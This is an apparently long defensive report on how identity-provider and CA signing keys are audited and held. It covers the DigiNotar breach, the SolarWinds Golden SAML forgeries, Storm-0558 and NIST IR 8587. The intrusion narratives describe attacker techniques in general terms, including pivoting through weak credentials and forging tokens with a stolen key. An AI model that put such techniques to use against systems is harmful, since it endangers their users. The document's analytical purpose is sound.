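Companies and the providers of their sign-in services already undergo audits, but the usual schemes have little to say about token-signing keys.

| Scheme | Rules for signing keys | Who can read the findings | Who can impose a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebTrust | Validated hardware, several people in control, a script for creating root keys | Everyone can read the opinion; few can read the test results | Browser makers |
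| SOC 2 | Protect keys, by methods the company chooses | Customers and others who agree to keep the report confidential | Customers, by leaving |
| ISO 27001 | Have rules for cryptography and key management | The company decides who sees the audit report; it usually shows the certificate to anyone | The certification firm, by withdrawing the certificate |
| FedRAMP | Manage keys by a documented method and use FIPS-validated cryptography | Mainly US federal agencies | The US government, by withdrawing authorisation |

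SOC 2 is the American accountants' scheme for reporting on companies that provide services to others. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one day, and a type 2 report covers how they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The company describes its own controls and the accountant tests them. The criteria mention protecting cryptographic keys when the company creates, stores, uses and destroys them, but only as a "point of focus", which is guidance, not a requirement. A company that keeps its token-signing key in an encrypted file that either of two administrators can open alone could probably get a clean report.

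ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Certification lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The company decides which of the standard's controls apply to it and must justify any it leaves out. The control on cryptography calls for the company to write its own rules for managing keys.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, is stricter. Every year, an independent assessor tests the service against a list of controls from NIST's catalogue. The service must use FIPS-validated cryptography, though a level 1 software module is enough. In November 2023 NIST added a control to the catalogue for identity providers, with an optional extension on protecting the keys behind access tokens. FedRAMP had published its lists of required controls that May, so the lists included neither.

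None of the three schemes requires a level 3 HSM, a key ceremony or a quorum for a token-signing key. A customer who sees one of these badges on a cloud provider's website learns almost nothing about who can use the key. The full SOC 2 report may be more useful, because the accountant lists each control and its test result. The customer should search the report for the token-signing key and, if the report doesn't mention it, ask the provider where the key is and who can sign with it.

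### What could replace a root programme

Chrome's policy does not apply to a company's internal CA, so no browser maker will intervene if the company handles its internal root badly. An administrator can even make the company's computers accept a root that Google has distrusted.

The company can still use the audit criteria. CPA Canada recommends them as a benchmark for organisations that assess their own private CAs, and an accountant can audit a CA that doesn't serve the public web. CertiPath (2026) published the opinion from such an audit of its bridge CA, which links its member organisations' CAs so that each can accept the others' certificates. The members have a reason to read the opinion and can leave if they are not satisfied with it.

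Inside a company, someone has to take the members' place. That person should receive the long version of the audit report, should not report to the head of the identity team, and needs the technical means to make applications stop accepting a key. That last power could make the person's account an identity root, but the company can avoid this by letting the account remove keys but not add them. An intruder who took over the account could then stop people from logging in but couldn't forge a token.

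The threat of removal is harder to believe when many people depend on the provider. Google could drop Netlock because Netlock's customers had other CAs to choose from. Dropping the operator of Let's Encrypt would be much harder, since it issued about 47% of the unexpired certificates in Unmitigated Risk's count. A company with a single identity provider has a more extreme version of this problem. Cutting off the provider would stop everybody's work, so no executive would do it over a missing signature in a safe log.

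Smaller penalties would be more credible. Chrome usually refuses a CA's new certificates and lets the old ones expire. A company could similarly refuse to connect new applications to the identity provider until the identity team has fixed a fault. It could also disconnect only its most valuable system, which at a frontier lab might be the store of model weights, if the people who run that system have another way to log in. The lab could give its customers, its insurer or outside assessors a contractual right to see the audit report, so that its executives couldn't quietly ignore a bad one.

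The company should set deadlines for these penalties in advance. In the Observatory's data, the median time between a CA's first incident and the decision to distrust it was 3.2 years, and in 10 of the 16 cases the CA had a documented pattern of earlier incidents. An identity team that leaves custodians' cards in the HSM should have to fix the problem within days.

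## The DigiNotar collapse

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that began in 1998 as a venture of notaries. The American company Vasco bought it in early 2011. DigiNotar kept its keys in HSMs inside a guarded room, required two people to approve each certificate, and had auditors examine it every year. In July 2011 an intruder used its keys to sign at least 531 false certificates, and DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

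Most of the evidence comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired on 30 August. Fox-IT's chief executive published a first account, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), six days later. The full investigation took another year. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) drew on disk copies from 265 systems. The investigators worked to a time limit and left several questions open. According to the trade magazine Computable, Vasco was unimpressed by Fox-IT's findings and hired another firm to investigate.

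### From the web servers to the CA servers

On 17 June 2011 the intruder took over two of DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated website software with known security holes. The intruder installed scripts that worked as a simple file manager, and from then on used the servers to move tools in and files out.

A settings file on one web server contained the login for a database on the office network, and the firewall let the web server connect to that database. The password was the user name followed by "12345!". The intruder probably used this login, and was running programs on the database server by that evening. From 29 June the intruder also controlled office machines through remote desktop connections disguised as ordinary web traffic.

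The CA servers were on a separate, more secure network, where the first suspicious activity dates from 1 July. Fox-IT never established how the intruder reached that network. The earliest traffic came from a workstation that nobody examined.

All the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, a group of computers that share administrator accounts, so the intruder could access all of them with a single user name and password. Prins described the password as easy to find by brute force, meaning that a program could try guesses until one worked. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder had compromised all eight CA servers. They list direct traces on only six, but the intruder also had administrator rights on the other two.

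### The false certificates

The intruder spent more than a week learning to use the CA software, which crashed at least once. On 10 July the intruder issued the first false certificate, which covered every address ending in google.com. By midnight there were 283, from two of the servers. The intruder issued 124 more on 18 July and another 124 on 20 July, for a total of 531.

Fox-IT recognised these certificates by their conspicuous names, so it could have missed others with ordinary names. Of the 531 certificates, 344 named websites, including those of Skype, Facebook, the CIA and the anonymity network Tor. The other 187 had names such as "VeriSign Root CA", but none of the certificates that Fox-IT recovered had the setting needed to act as a CA.

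DigiNotar had an automated daily test that compared its certificates with its customer records, but it had stopped working and staff only restored it on 19 July. The test immediately found 128 certificates that no customer had ordered, and DigiNotar revoked them. The next morning, while an incident team was already at work, the CA software produced the last 124. DigiNotar later told Fox-IT that these were copies of the previous batch and that it had taken steps to prevent their release.

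By 27 July DigiNotar had revoked 332 certificates and believed it had contained the intrusion. It had missed at least 199 others, including one for Google, because the intruder had deleted their records from the database.

### Interception and exposure

From 4 August somebody used this certificate to intercept Google traffic on a large scale in Iran. The attacker probably planted false entries in the address directories of Iranian internet providers, so that people who typed a Google address reached the attacker's server instead. Their browsers checked with DigiNotar whether the certificate was still valid. DigiNotar's server returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses. The attacker could read these people's email, copy the cookies that kept them logged in, and use their mailboxes to reset passwords at other services.

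Google's browser, Chrome, made an extra check on certificates for Google's sites and rejected this one. An Iranian user posted the warning on a Google forum, and the German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar on 29 August. DigiNotar couldn't find the certificate in its software, so to revoke it, staff had to create a second certificate with the same serial number and revoke that one, which they did by 19:09.

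The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that still trusted the company then dropped it. The Dutch telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration for legally binding signatures on 14 September. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and a court in Haarlem declared it bankrupt the next day.

### Dates and figures that disagree

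Several accounts make DigiNotar's delay look longer than it was. iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* put the first intrusion "nearly three months" before the revocation of the Google certificate, but 17 June to 29 August is 73 days, or about ten weeks. DigiNotar didn't know about the intrusion for the first month. In *Operation Black Tulip*, l33tdawg (2011) wrote that DigiNotar noticed on "the 19th" straight after giving a date in June, so it reads as 19 June, but the month was July. The company therefore kept quiet for 41 days.

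Even Fox-IT's first account has a mistake of this kind. Prins gave 29 July as the date DigiNotar found and revoked the Google certificate, but gave the correct date, 29 August, three pages later.

The mass interception lasted 25 days, although *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, says the eavesdropping lasted almost two months. Fifty days did pass between the first false certificate and the revocation of the Google one, and somebody may have used other false certificates on a small scale.

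Estimates of the share of victims in Iran also vary. Prins put it above 99% of addresses, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues put it at 95%. The 95% figure seems to be a share of requests (634,665 of 665,974). Hoogstraaten and colleagues also counted roughly 6,000 addresses outside Iran, which implies that about 98% of addresses were Iranian. Most of the foreign addresses belonged to services that people use to disguise their location, so nearly all the victims were probably in Iran.

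### Did staff leave the cards in?

DigiNotar's HSM could use a CA's key only after an authorised employee had inserted a smart card and typed a PIN. The intruder was working remotely and could do neither, so the keys that signed the false certificates must already have been active.

Fox-IT found further evidence of this in the logs. Many of DigiNotar's CAs automatically published lists of revoked certificates at regular intervals, and each list needed a signature from the CA's key. Excluding the test server, Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 35 such CAs on five servers. These CAs' keys must have been active more or less continuously.

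The obvious explanation is that staff left the cards in the HSM, but Fox-IT could not confirm this. DigiNotar had no record of when anyone inserted or removed a card. The HSM erased its short log whenever it was switched off, and someone had switched it off before Fox-IT arrived. Fox-IT also did not determine whether one card could activate several keys, or whether the system could reactivate keys after a restart with nobody present.

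The intruder benefited equally either way, but the remedies differ. If staff forgot to remove the cards, a rule about removing them and a daily check would have helped. If DigiNotar left them in so that the system could run unattended, it would have had to change how it issued certificates.

The CA that served CCV, a company that handles card payments in shops, provides something close to an experiment in keeping a smart card locked away. DigiNotar said that this CA's card had stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. The intruder controlled this CA's server too and installed a password-cracking tool on it. Yet the CA's logs show no activity between 17 June and 22 July, and it was the only CA that Fox-IT cleared of possible misuse.

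This is good evidence for keeping cards locked away, though it has weaknesses. Fox-IT had only DigiNotar's account of the vault, and the intruder could alter the machine that held the logs. An intruder interested in Iranian email may also have had no use for payment terminal certificates.

### Practices that DigiNotar lacked

DigiNotar had no offline root. The root CA server was on the same network and in the same Windows domain as the other CA servers, and the root keys were active because the server was signing revocation lists automatically. On 2 July the intruder opened the page in the root CA's software for requesting a new CA certificate. Fox-IT found no sign that the intruder obtained one, but it found seven serial numbers on that server that matched no known certificate.

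An offline root would not have prevented the interception, because all 531 known false certificates came from six issuing CAs whose keys would have been online anyway. But with the root offline, DigiNotar could have assured browser makers that the intruder had not secretly created an issuing CA, and used the root to revoke the six and replace them. Browser makers might still have refused to trust the company, given how long it had kept quiet about the breach.

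DigiNotar issued government certificates through an issuing CA under the Dutch state's root, but it did not hold the root key. The state could therefore cut off DigiNotar's branch while other companies' government certificates continued to work.

DigiNotar also kept the CA servers' logs on the servers themselves. Somebody, presumably the intruder, switched off logging for eight hours on the server that issued government certificates. Another server's logs have a gap of six and a half hours. Suspicious entries in these logs were still useful clues, but a lack of them didn't prove that nothing had happened.

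### Practices that the intruder got around

Other protections existed, and some of them were strict, but they didn't cover the route that the intruder took.

| Practice | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A guarded room with a hand scanner, a PIN and interlocking doors | Administrators could operate the servers inside by remote desktop, and so could the intruder |
| Two people to approve each certificate | They gave approval in a separate program, and the CA software automatically signed the requests it received |
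| A network of 24 segments | The firewall's 156 rules contained many exceptions |
| An intrusion prevention system | It stood outside the firewall in its default configuration and raised many false alarms |
| A daily comparison of certificates with customer records | It was broken until 19 July |

A larger quorum would not have helped either, since the keys stayed active after staff had unlocked them.

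The audits belong in this group too. DigiNotar was audited every year, and according to Prins a security firm also tested its systems regularly. Yet he found unpatched web servers, no antivirus software on the machines he investigated and a weak password for the whole domain. Either the auditors and testers missed these faults or DigiNotar failed to fix them, and Fox-IT did not establish which. There had also been an earlier warning, as the security company F-Secure reported signs that somebody had broken into DigiNotar's website in May 2009.

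The case offers little evidence about key ceremonies. Nobody has suggested that DigiNotar created its keys badly, and a perfect ceremony would not have stopped an intruder from using them years later.

### Practices that worked

The HSM seems to have served its main purpose of preventing private keys from being copied. Fox-IT found no evidence that the intruder copied one, though the intruder may have tried. On one CA server, the files used to connect to the HSM had unusual dates from the night of 2 July, but they were identical to the manufacturer's originals. DigiNotar shut down the CA servers on the night of 21 July, and the last known false certificates date from the day before. This is consistent with the keys never leaving the HSM, although a thief with a copy could have backdated certificates.

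Logs kept away from the CA servers also helped investigators. The firewall stored its records on a separate machine, and Fox-IT used nearly 113 million of them, covering two months, to follow the intruder from one network to the next. DigiNotar's records of validity checks showed how many addresses the interception had reached.

The daily comparison worked as soon as staff repaired it. If it had been running on 10 July, DigiNotar would probably have caught the intruder within a day and had about half as many false certificates to deal with.

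### How DigiNotar lost its CAs without losing its keys

Even if every key stayed inside the HSM, DigiNotar could no longer tell its own certificates from the intruder's. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the CA software might be able to issue a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, differing only in the public key. The intruder could also have backed up the database and logs, issued certificates, and restored the backup to remove the evidence.

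A CA revokes certificates by serial number, so it can't revoke one it doesn't know about. On four servers, Fox-IT found 236 serial numbers that matched no certificate. Some may have come from software errors, but DigiNotar could not prove that, and every certificate from the compromised servers became suspect.

What DigiNotar needed was a reliable list of everything that its keys had signed. An HSM protects a key without necessarily keeping such a list, and the list in DigiNotar's database was one that the intruder could edit. (Certificate Transparency now gives outsiders a list of their own.)

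The CA Comodo had a similar intrusion in March 2011, and the intruder left the same Persian phrase at both companies. Comodo identified nine false certificates, told browser makers within days and stayed in business. But at Comodo the intruder used a reseller's account and never reached the CA servers, so Comodo could be much more confident that there were only nine.

Theft of the keys would still have been worse, because a thief could have kept signing certificates after DigiNotar switched off its servers. But preventing theft isn't enough to save a CA if an intruder can use its keys and erase the record of having done so.

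### Why the Dutch state could not simply drop the certificates

On 30 August DigiNotar told the government that the intruder had affected only its own-brand certificates. Three days later Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out false government certificates. Officials feared serious economic disruption, according to *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis* by the Dutch justice ministry's inspectorate, the Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie.

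Besides securing websites, DigiNotar's certificates were used by computers at the tax office, the land registry and many businesses to exchange messages automatically. An automated system that rejects a certificate usually stops, whereas a person who sees a browser warning can telephone instead. Revoking all of the certificates overnight might have interrupted tax filings and payments.

The government also didn't know exactly who depended on them. The crisis team's advisers struggled to predict the consequences because information about the users arrived in fragments. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a government audit of the state's response, found that the criteria for supervision had been unclear. According to Computable, the Dutch Safety Board later concluded that the heads of public bodies were too remote from digital security.

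The government therefore publicly withdrew its trust but left the certificates working while their users replaced them. With Vasco's agreement, it took over DigiNotar's operations. It wanted to keep revocation and record-keeping going during the transition, and to persuade browser makers not to reject every certificate under the state's root.

Microsoft prepared an update to block all of DigiNotar's certificates on Windows. Dutch officials wanted more time, so Microsoft held the update back in the Netherlands for a week. DigiNotar's government certificates and those for legally binding signatures were not all revoked until 28 September, 25 days after the government declared them untrustworthy. Some certificates for filing taxes lasted even longer, because the tax office took extra precautions and accepted the remaining risk.

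A company with one identity provider could face the same choice. The choice would be much easier if the company kept a current list of the systems that rely on each key and had rehearsed replacing the keys.

### What six weeks of silence cost

Mass interception began 16 days after DigiNotar discovered the false certificates. By 28 July the company also had evidence that someone in Iran had checked whether one of them was valid. If DigiNotar had told browser makers then, they could probably have protected most of the people using those 298,140 addresses. Browser makers can block an entire CA, so they would not have needed the missing serial number.

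DigiNotar could also have discovered the interception itself. In August, roughly a tenth of the validity checks that reached its server concerned a certificate not in its records. Nobody compared the checks with the records, and the server, following the standard of the time, returned "good" for any serial number that DigiNotar had not revoked. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to return "revoked" for any certificate missing from the records.

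ENISA listed the failure to report the attack first among the three major issues it identified. Staying silent probably also ended any chance DigiNotar had of surviving. When Mozilla announced that it was permanently removing DigiNotar, it gave three reasons: the failure to notify, the unknown extent of the breach, and the real attacks on users.

### The rules that followed

On 8 September 2011 Mozilla gave every CA in its root programme about a week to check its systems for intrusion and to confirm that any account able to issue certificates required more than a password. In August 2012 the CA/Browser Forum adopted the first version of its network security requirements, which took effect the following January. Several of these rules, and others from the next few years, correspond closely to the failures at DigiNotar.

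| At DigiNotar | Later rule |
|---|---|
| Root keys active on a networked server | CAs had to keep root systems offline or disconnected from all other networks (the Forum dropped this in 2024) |
| One weak administrator password | Administrators of certificate systems need multi-factor login |
| Outdated software on web servers | CAs must scan for vulnerabilities every quarter, and had 96 hours to fix a critical one or plan how to |
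| Nobody noticed gaps in the logs | Staff must regularly review the logs and check that logging works |
| "Good" as the answer for unknown certificates | Since August 2013, a CA's server may not give this answer for a certificate the CA never issued |
| Six weeks of silence | A 2014 EU regulation gave CAs 24 hours to report a serious breach to their supervisor |

The Forum was already drafting its Baseline Requirements before the DigiNotar intrusion, and the Comodo case had alarmed browser makers a few months earlier, so DigiNotar was not the only cause. But the DigiNotar case remained a reference point. Six years later, Wilson (2017), in *Black Tulip Report on DigiNotar*, sent Fox-IT's final report to the Forum's network security group.

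The new rules still allow an issuing CA to keep its key active all day, as DigiNotar did. They are therefore meant to keep intruders away from the servers that can use the key, and to make sure that somebody notices if an intruder gets in.

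## How corporate identity-provider keys are held

Like DigiNotar's issuing keys, a token-signing key has to stay active all day. Some companies run their own identity provider and keep the key in software or in an HSM added to the server. Many others rent the service from Microsoft, Okta or Google, which holds the key for them. A company that rents usually gets better protection than it would have arranged for itself, but it can check very little of that protection.

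### Software keys on the company's own server

Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) generates its first token-signing key during installation, without requiring anyone to attend or approve it. AD FS encrypts the private key and stores it in its settings database. The key that decrypts it is in Active Directory, the company's central record of users and computers, where the AD FS service account can read it. This lets several AD FS servers share one signing key without anyone copying files between them.

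The encryption stops a thief who steals only the database. It doesn't stop someone who controls an AD FS server, its service account or the directory itself. Suppose four people administer the AD FS servers, six administer the directory and three look after the backups of both. Each of the thirteen could copy the key alone, without a colleague's agreement. If each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the invented figure used earlier for custodians, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.95^13, or about 49%. Under a 3-of-7 quorum, at least three of the seven custodians would have to be corrupt, and the chance of that was 0.38%.

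AD FS is better at replacing keys. By default, each signing certificate lasts 365 days. AD FS creates the next key 20 days before the old certificate expires and starts signing with it five days later. Applications that regularly read the server's published key set pick up the new key automatically, but for the others an administrator has to install it by hand.

Keycloak, an open-source identity server that began at Red Hat, generates keys when an administrator creates a realm, which is a separate set of users and applications, and stores them in its database. Anyone who can read the database or a full backup can copy them. Keycloak's manual suggests creating new keys every three to six months and deleting the old ones a month or two later, but an administrator has to remember to do this, so a forgotten key can go on signing for years. In *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, Łaskawiec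 (2026) compared Keycloak with NIST's draft guidance in January. The draft advised replacing signing keys automatically, and Keycloak's developers had only a request for something similar in their backlog.

A company that runs its own server can inspect everything on it, including the settings, the logs and the list of administrators, so it can find out who is currently able to copy a software key. It can't show that nobody has already copied it, because copying doesn't alter the key and reading a backup often leaves no trace that anyone would look at.

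### The same server with an HSM

AD FS can also sign with a key inside an HSM, as Microsoft recommends in its advice on securing AD FS. The company's own staff then generate the key in the device. The thirteen administrators can no longer copy it, although those who control the server can still have it sign anything. Keycloak's standard options store the key in a database or a key file, so a company that wants to use an HSM will typically need a plug-in.

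A company with an HSM could copy most of what a CA does, including the ceremony, the auditor, and a quorum for settings and backups. It knows the device's model and can look up its FIPS certificate. But the software doesn't require any of this, and a single administrator can set everything up in an afternoon.

AD FS automatically replaces only the keys it generates itself, so an administrator who moves the key into an HSM has to turn off automatic replacement. From then on, the administrator must create each new key, obtain a certificate for it and make sure every application has the certificate before the switch. If the administrator gets this wrong, staff can't log in. The HSM makes the key much harder to copy, but the extra work and risk give the company a reason to put off replacing it. That delay can be harmful, as Microsoft discovered with one of its own keys.

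### Keys held by Microsoft, Okta and Google

With a hosted provider, the customer never has a copy of the key, so the customer's administrators can't leak it. Most hosted providers support two sign-in standards, the older SAML and the newer OpenID Connect, and handle the keys for each quite differently.

| | Microsoft Entra | Okta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who generates the key | Microsoft; a customer may supply its own for a SAML application | Okta | Google |
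| Where the key sits | Azure's HSM service, for access tokens | An encrypted store for each customer; the signing hardware is not clearly disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Who can copy it | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Who shares an OpenID Connect key | Most customers in the same cloud | Nobody; each customer has its own | Everyone who uses "Sign in with Google" |
| Replacement of OpenID Connect keys | Automatic, at no fixed interval | Automatic, about four times a year, unless the customer chooses to do it manually | Automatic, at no fixed interval |
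| Usual life of a SAML certificate | 3 years | 10 years | 5 years |

The long lifetimes in the last row are due to the applications. Software that uses OpenID Connect normally fetches the published key set automatically, and Microsoft advises developers to check for new keys every day. Many SAML applications instead accept one certificate that someone has pasted into a settings page. Suppose 200 of a company's 300 applications use SAML and each has its own certificate, as in Entra. Staff would have to replace about 67 certificates a year if each lasted three years, or about 811 a year if each lasted 90 days. A mistake in any replacement would lock people out of that application.

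Long-lived SAML keys are less dangerous than their lifetime suggests. In Entra, a thief who steals the key for one SAML application can forge logins only to that application, whereas a shared OpenID Connect key could be used against many customers. But three years is a long time for a stolen key to work if it gives access to the payroll system. A customer that supplies its own key also risks leaving copies behind, because the key was a file on somebody's computer before it reached Microsoft.

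None of the three providers publishes an account of creating its signing keys that is comparable to GoDaddy's report on the Starfield ceremony. Customers don't learn how many employees could export a key, whether two of them must act together, how many backups exist, or who, if anyone, witnessed the keys being created. SOC 2 and FedRAMP don't require the providers to answer these questions.

Providers have good reason to keep their key custodians' names secret, since a spy who had the names would know whom to bribe, but they could disclose more than they do without naming anyone. For example, Google's documentation on how it encrypts stored data explains that backups of that system's top key are kept on hardware devices in safes at several locations, and that fewer than 20 employees can open the safes. Customers would learn a good deal from a similar description of how token-signing keys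 are held.

Customers can see the provider's published key set, which lists each key's identifier, type and length. Anyone can download it daily and record when keys are added or removed. A company could automate this in an hour or so. It would then know if the provider had left a key in place for too long, but not who could use that key.

Many companies combine two of these arrangements by renting Entra but having it send people to the company's own AD FS server to log in. Entra accepts tokens that AD FS signs, so a thief with the AD FS key can get into the cloud service as well as the company's own applications. Such a company has the weaknesses of both arrangements, and has to protect its AD FS key as carefully as it expects Microsoft to protect the Entra key.

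### The SolarWinds campaign

The intruders in the SolarWinds campaign exploited this combination in 2020. They hid malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' network management program, and up to 18,000 customers installed the update. The intruders then targeted a much smaller number of these customers. At some, they took over the accounts that ran AD FS, stole the token-signing key and forged tokens for Microsoft's cloud services. The US government attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

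A forged token can also contain a claim that the user has passed a multi-factor login. The cloud service cannot check this because it has delegated the login to AD FS. The intruders could therefore read staff email even if staff were using hardware keys correctly.

The intruders forged tokens at only some of the nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the White House, in February 2021, counted as compromised. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, reports forged assertions at thousands of organisations, which seems too high and may reflect the number that installed the update.

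The security company CyberArk had already described the technique publicly in November 2017, calling it "Golden SAML". Companies had three years to move their keys into HSMs, but the default worked, so they had little reason to change it.

An HSM would have prevented the intruders from stealing the key, so they could no longer have used it once a company removed them from its servers. Without an HSM, a key stolen on a random day would have stayed valid for about six more months on average, if AD FS was replacing keys once a year. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, told victims to replace the signing certificate twice in quick succession, because AD FS keeps the previous one available after the first change.

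### Storm-0558

The second failure happened at a hosted provider. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador in Beijing. The group used a Microsoft token-signing key to forge tokens.

The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents. The Board called the intrusion preventable and blamed a "cascade" of errors at Microsoft.

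Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook addresses, and was due to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and after one such change contributed to a major outage, Microsoft stopped replacing them. It had no automatic system for replacing keys and no alarm for keys that were too old. The key was therefore still valid when the intruders used it, 26 months after its retirement date.

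A consumer key shouldn't have given access to government mailboxes in any case. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing its consumer and business keys through a common list. Developers of its mail service later adopted the list and assumed that a shared software library would check that each key matched the account type. The library didn't do this automatically, so the mail service accepted a consumer key's signature on a token for a business user.

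Nobody knows how the intruders got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that a signing system had crashed in April 2021, that the crash record had accidentally included the key, and that the intruders had found the record through an engineer's account. Microsoft never found a crash record containing the key, and it corrected its explanation in March 2024. The Board learned that Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses. Mascellino calls the key "exposed by mistake", which is more definite than the evidence allows. An insider or a break-in at the key store would fit the known facts about as well as accidental exposure.

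Not knowing how the intruders got the key makes it hard to decide which CA practices to copy. An HSM would have stopped the key from leaking in a crash record, while a quorum would be the remedy if a corrupt employee exported it. Other practices would have helped however the intruders got the key, most clearly retiring it on time.

The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion in June 2023, through an alert the department had written to flag unusual mailbox access. The alert depended on detailed logs that Microsoft supplied at the time only to customers with a more expensive licence, so some of the other victims had no comparable way to notice. Microsoft later gave more customers these logs at no extra charge.

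Outsiders could also have noticed the old key. After the attack, the security company Wiz compared archived copies of Microsoft's public key list and identified the likely key, whose certificate had expired in April 2021. For two years, anyone who downloaded the list could have seen the date and asked Microsoft why the key was still there. Apparently nobody asked, or nobody got an answer. If a CA had left an expired certificate in service, researchers would have filed reports about it within days.

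### What Google, Amazon and Oracle did differently

The Board also concluded that Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Google had rebuilt its identity system after Chinese intruders broke into its network in 2009. Where possible, it began to give each credential a unique identifier and record it in a database. When somebody presents a credential, Google looks for its record, and a forged token fails because it has no record. Google also automated the replacement of keys wherever possible and shortened the life of tokens that it doesn't record.

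Google's database is the kind of list that DigiNotar lacked. An intruder with the signing key would also have to add false records to the database, which is on a separate system. Every check requires a lookup, so the database has to be running whenever anybody wants to log in. Google can do these lookups for its own services, but the database doesn't protect an outside application that checks only the signature on a Google token.

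AWS and Oracle reduce their reliance on tokens that work for anyone who has them. In both clouds, a program usually signs each request with its own secret, so someone who intercepts a request can't use it to make a different one. Practices the Board found at one or more providers other than Microsoft included frequent automatic key replacement, separate keys for each customer, secure storage, and a common library for checking tokens. These are all ordinary practices, and Microsoft already had several of them for business accounts.

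The comparison doesn't show that the other three companies would have withstood the same attack, because the Board examined Microsoft after a breach and relied largely on what the competitors chose to explain about themselves. But several of the differences were clearly in design, and they help explain why the stolen key was so useful.

### Microsoft's repairs

In late June 2023, Microsoft blocked tokens signed with the stolen key. It also moved its consumer keys into the better-protected store it used for business systems. That November it launched the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, which it enlarged after the Board reported.

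By September 2024, Microsoft's consumer and business sign-in systems were generating and storing their access-token signing keys in Azure's HSM service and replacing them automatically, in both the public and US government clouds. These changes addressed manual replacement and weaker storage, the two faults Microsoft could be sure of in its handling of the key.

Microsoft then began moving the servers that request signatures from the HSMs to confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that an administrator of the underlying computer can't read it. In April 2025 it reported that the consumer signing service had moved. The business service moved more slowly, and by November 2025 about 95% of its signing machines had moved. Microsoft's standard library was also checking about 94% of the tokens that Entra issued for Microsoft's own applications, up from 73% in September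 2024.

The last 6% matter disproportionately because the intruders in 2023 needed only one service that checked tokens badly. They would presumably look for the next one among the applications that haven't yet changed, and Microsoft's customers can't see which applications those are.

Customers can confirm from the published list that keys now change, but they have only Microsoft's word for whether the private keys are in HSMs and how many employees could authorise an export. The Board could question Microsoft about such things until January 2025, when the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members, who were then investigating a different Chinese campaign against telephone companies. Hosted identity providers thereby lost the closest thing they had to an outside examiner, while browser makers still monitor public CAs.

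### NIST's guidance on token-signing keys

IR 8587 is the closest thing to a rulebook. NIST published it on 15 September 2026 as the final version of Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft. NIST and CISA wrote it together in response to the SolarWinds and Storm-0558 intrusions. It is for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, and is voluntary unless another policy or contract makes it binding. Galluzzo told Pogorelec that anyone who uses tokens can draw on it, "whether they are in government or commercial industry".

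Both versions sort systems by how much harm a breach would do, using the US government's three classes: low, moderate and high impact. A system is high-impact if a breach could have severe or catastrophic effects. Few people would put a frontier lab's store of model weights in a lower class.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final version, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest use of a signing key | 30 days for a cloud key that customers share, 3 months for one customer's cloud key, 1 year for a company's own server | 90 days for high-impact systems, 1 year for others |
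| Storage, moderate impact and above | An HSM, a secure processor built into the server, or confidential computing | Hardware-backed or isolated storage, and never permanently on the machines that use the key |
| Extra rule for high impact | An HSM is compulsory | Signing must take place in an isolated environment |
| Life of a token | An hour at most | An hour at most |

The draft's limits on signing keys were recommendations, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid had asked specifically for comments on them. The final limits depend on how much damage a breach could do and no longer on who runs the server. For a high-impact system on a company's own premises, the limit has fallen from a year to 90 days. For a key that many cloud customers share, it has risen from 30 days to 90, or to a year if the system isn't high-impact. The longer limit for shared keys looks like a step backwards, because Storm-0558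 stole a key of that kind.

The change has some merit. Every replacement risks an outage, and an outage led Microsoft to stop replacing keys. A provider that reliably replaces keys every 90 days is better than one that aims for 30 and gives up. Under a 90-day limit, Microsoft would have replaced the 2016 key about 28 times before the intruders used it. But a provider with good automation could manage 30 days just as easily, and the providers had a say in the final text. According to Mascellino, nearly 250 public comments shaped it, and Google, Microsoft, Okta, AWS and Oracle were among the companies that contributed through a CISA partnership.

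It is less clear whether NIST kept the HSM rule. The draft required HSMs for high-impact systems and allowed the other two kinds of hardware only below that level. Mascellino mentions hardware-backed or isolated storage and an isolated signing environment, but not HSMs. NIST may have relaxed the rule so that confidential computing qualifies. A company that wants the stricter standard can follow the draft, which described confidential computing as cheaper or faster than dedicated hardware but easier to attack.

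Several other rules would have blocked one of the two intrusions. Under the final version, providers must limit each key to the narrowest sensible group of users, and must not use a key that is valid outside a federally authorised environment to sign tokens inside one. Under that rule, the attackers could not have used a consumer key to read the State Department's mail. The draft called for organisations to destroy every copy of a retired key, including backups, and suggested that they watch for tokens that reference a retired key as a sign of misuse. If Microsoft had retired the key on time and then watched for it, the first forged token would have triggered an alert and would not have given access to a mailbox.

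The draft also required organisations to generate signing keys in FIPS-validated modules and to record who may receive a backup. It recommended an inventory listing each key's purpose, location and expected life. It advised providers to sign the published key set where feasible, a scheme university federations have used for years.

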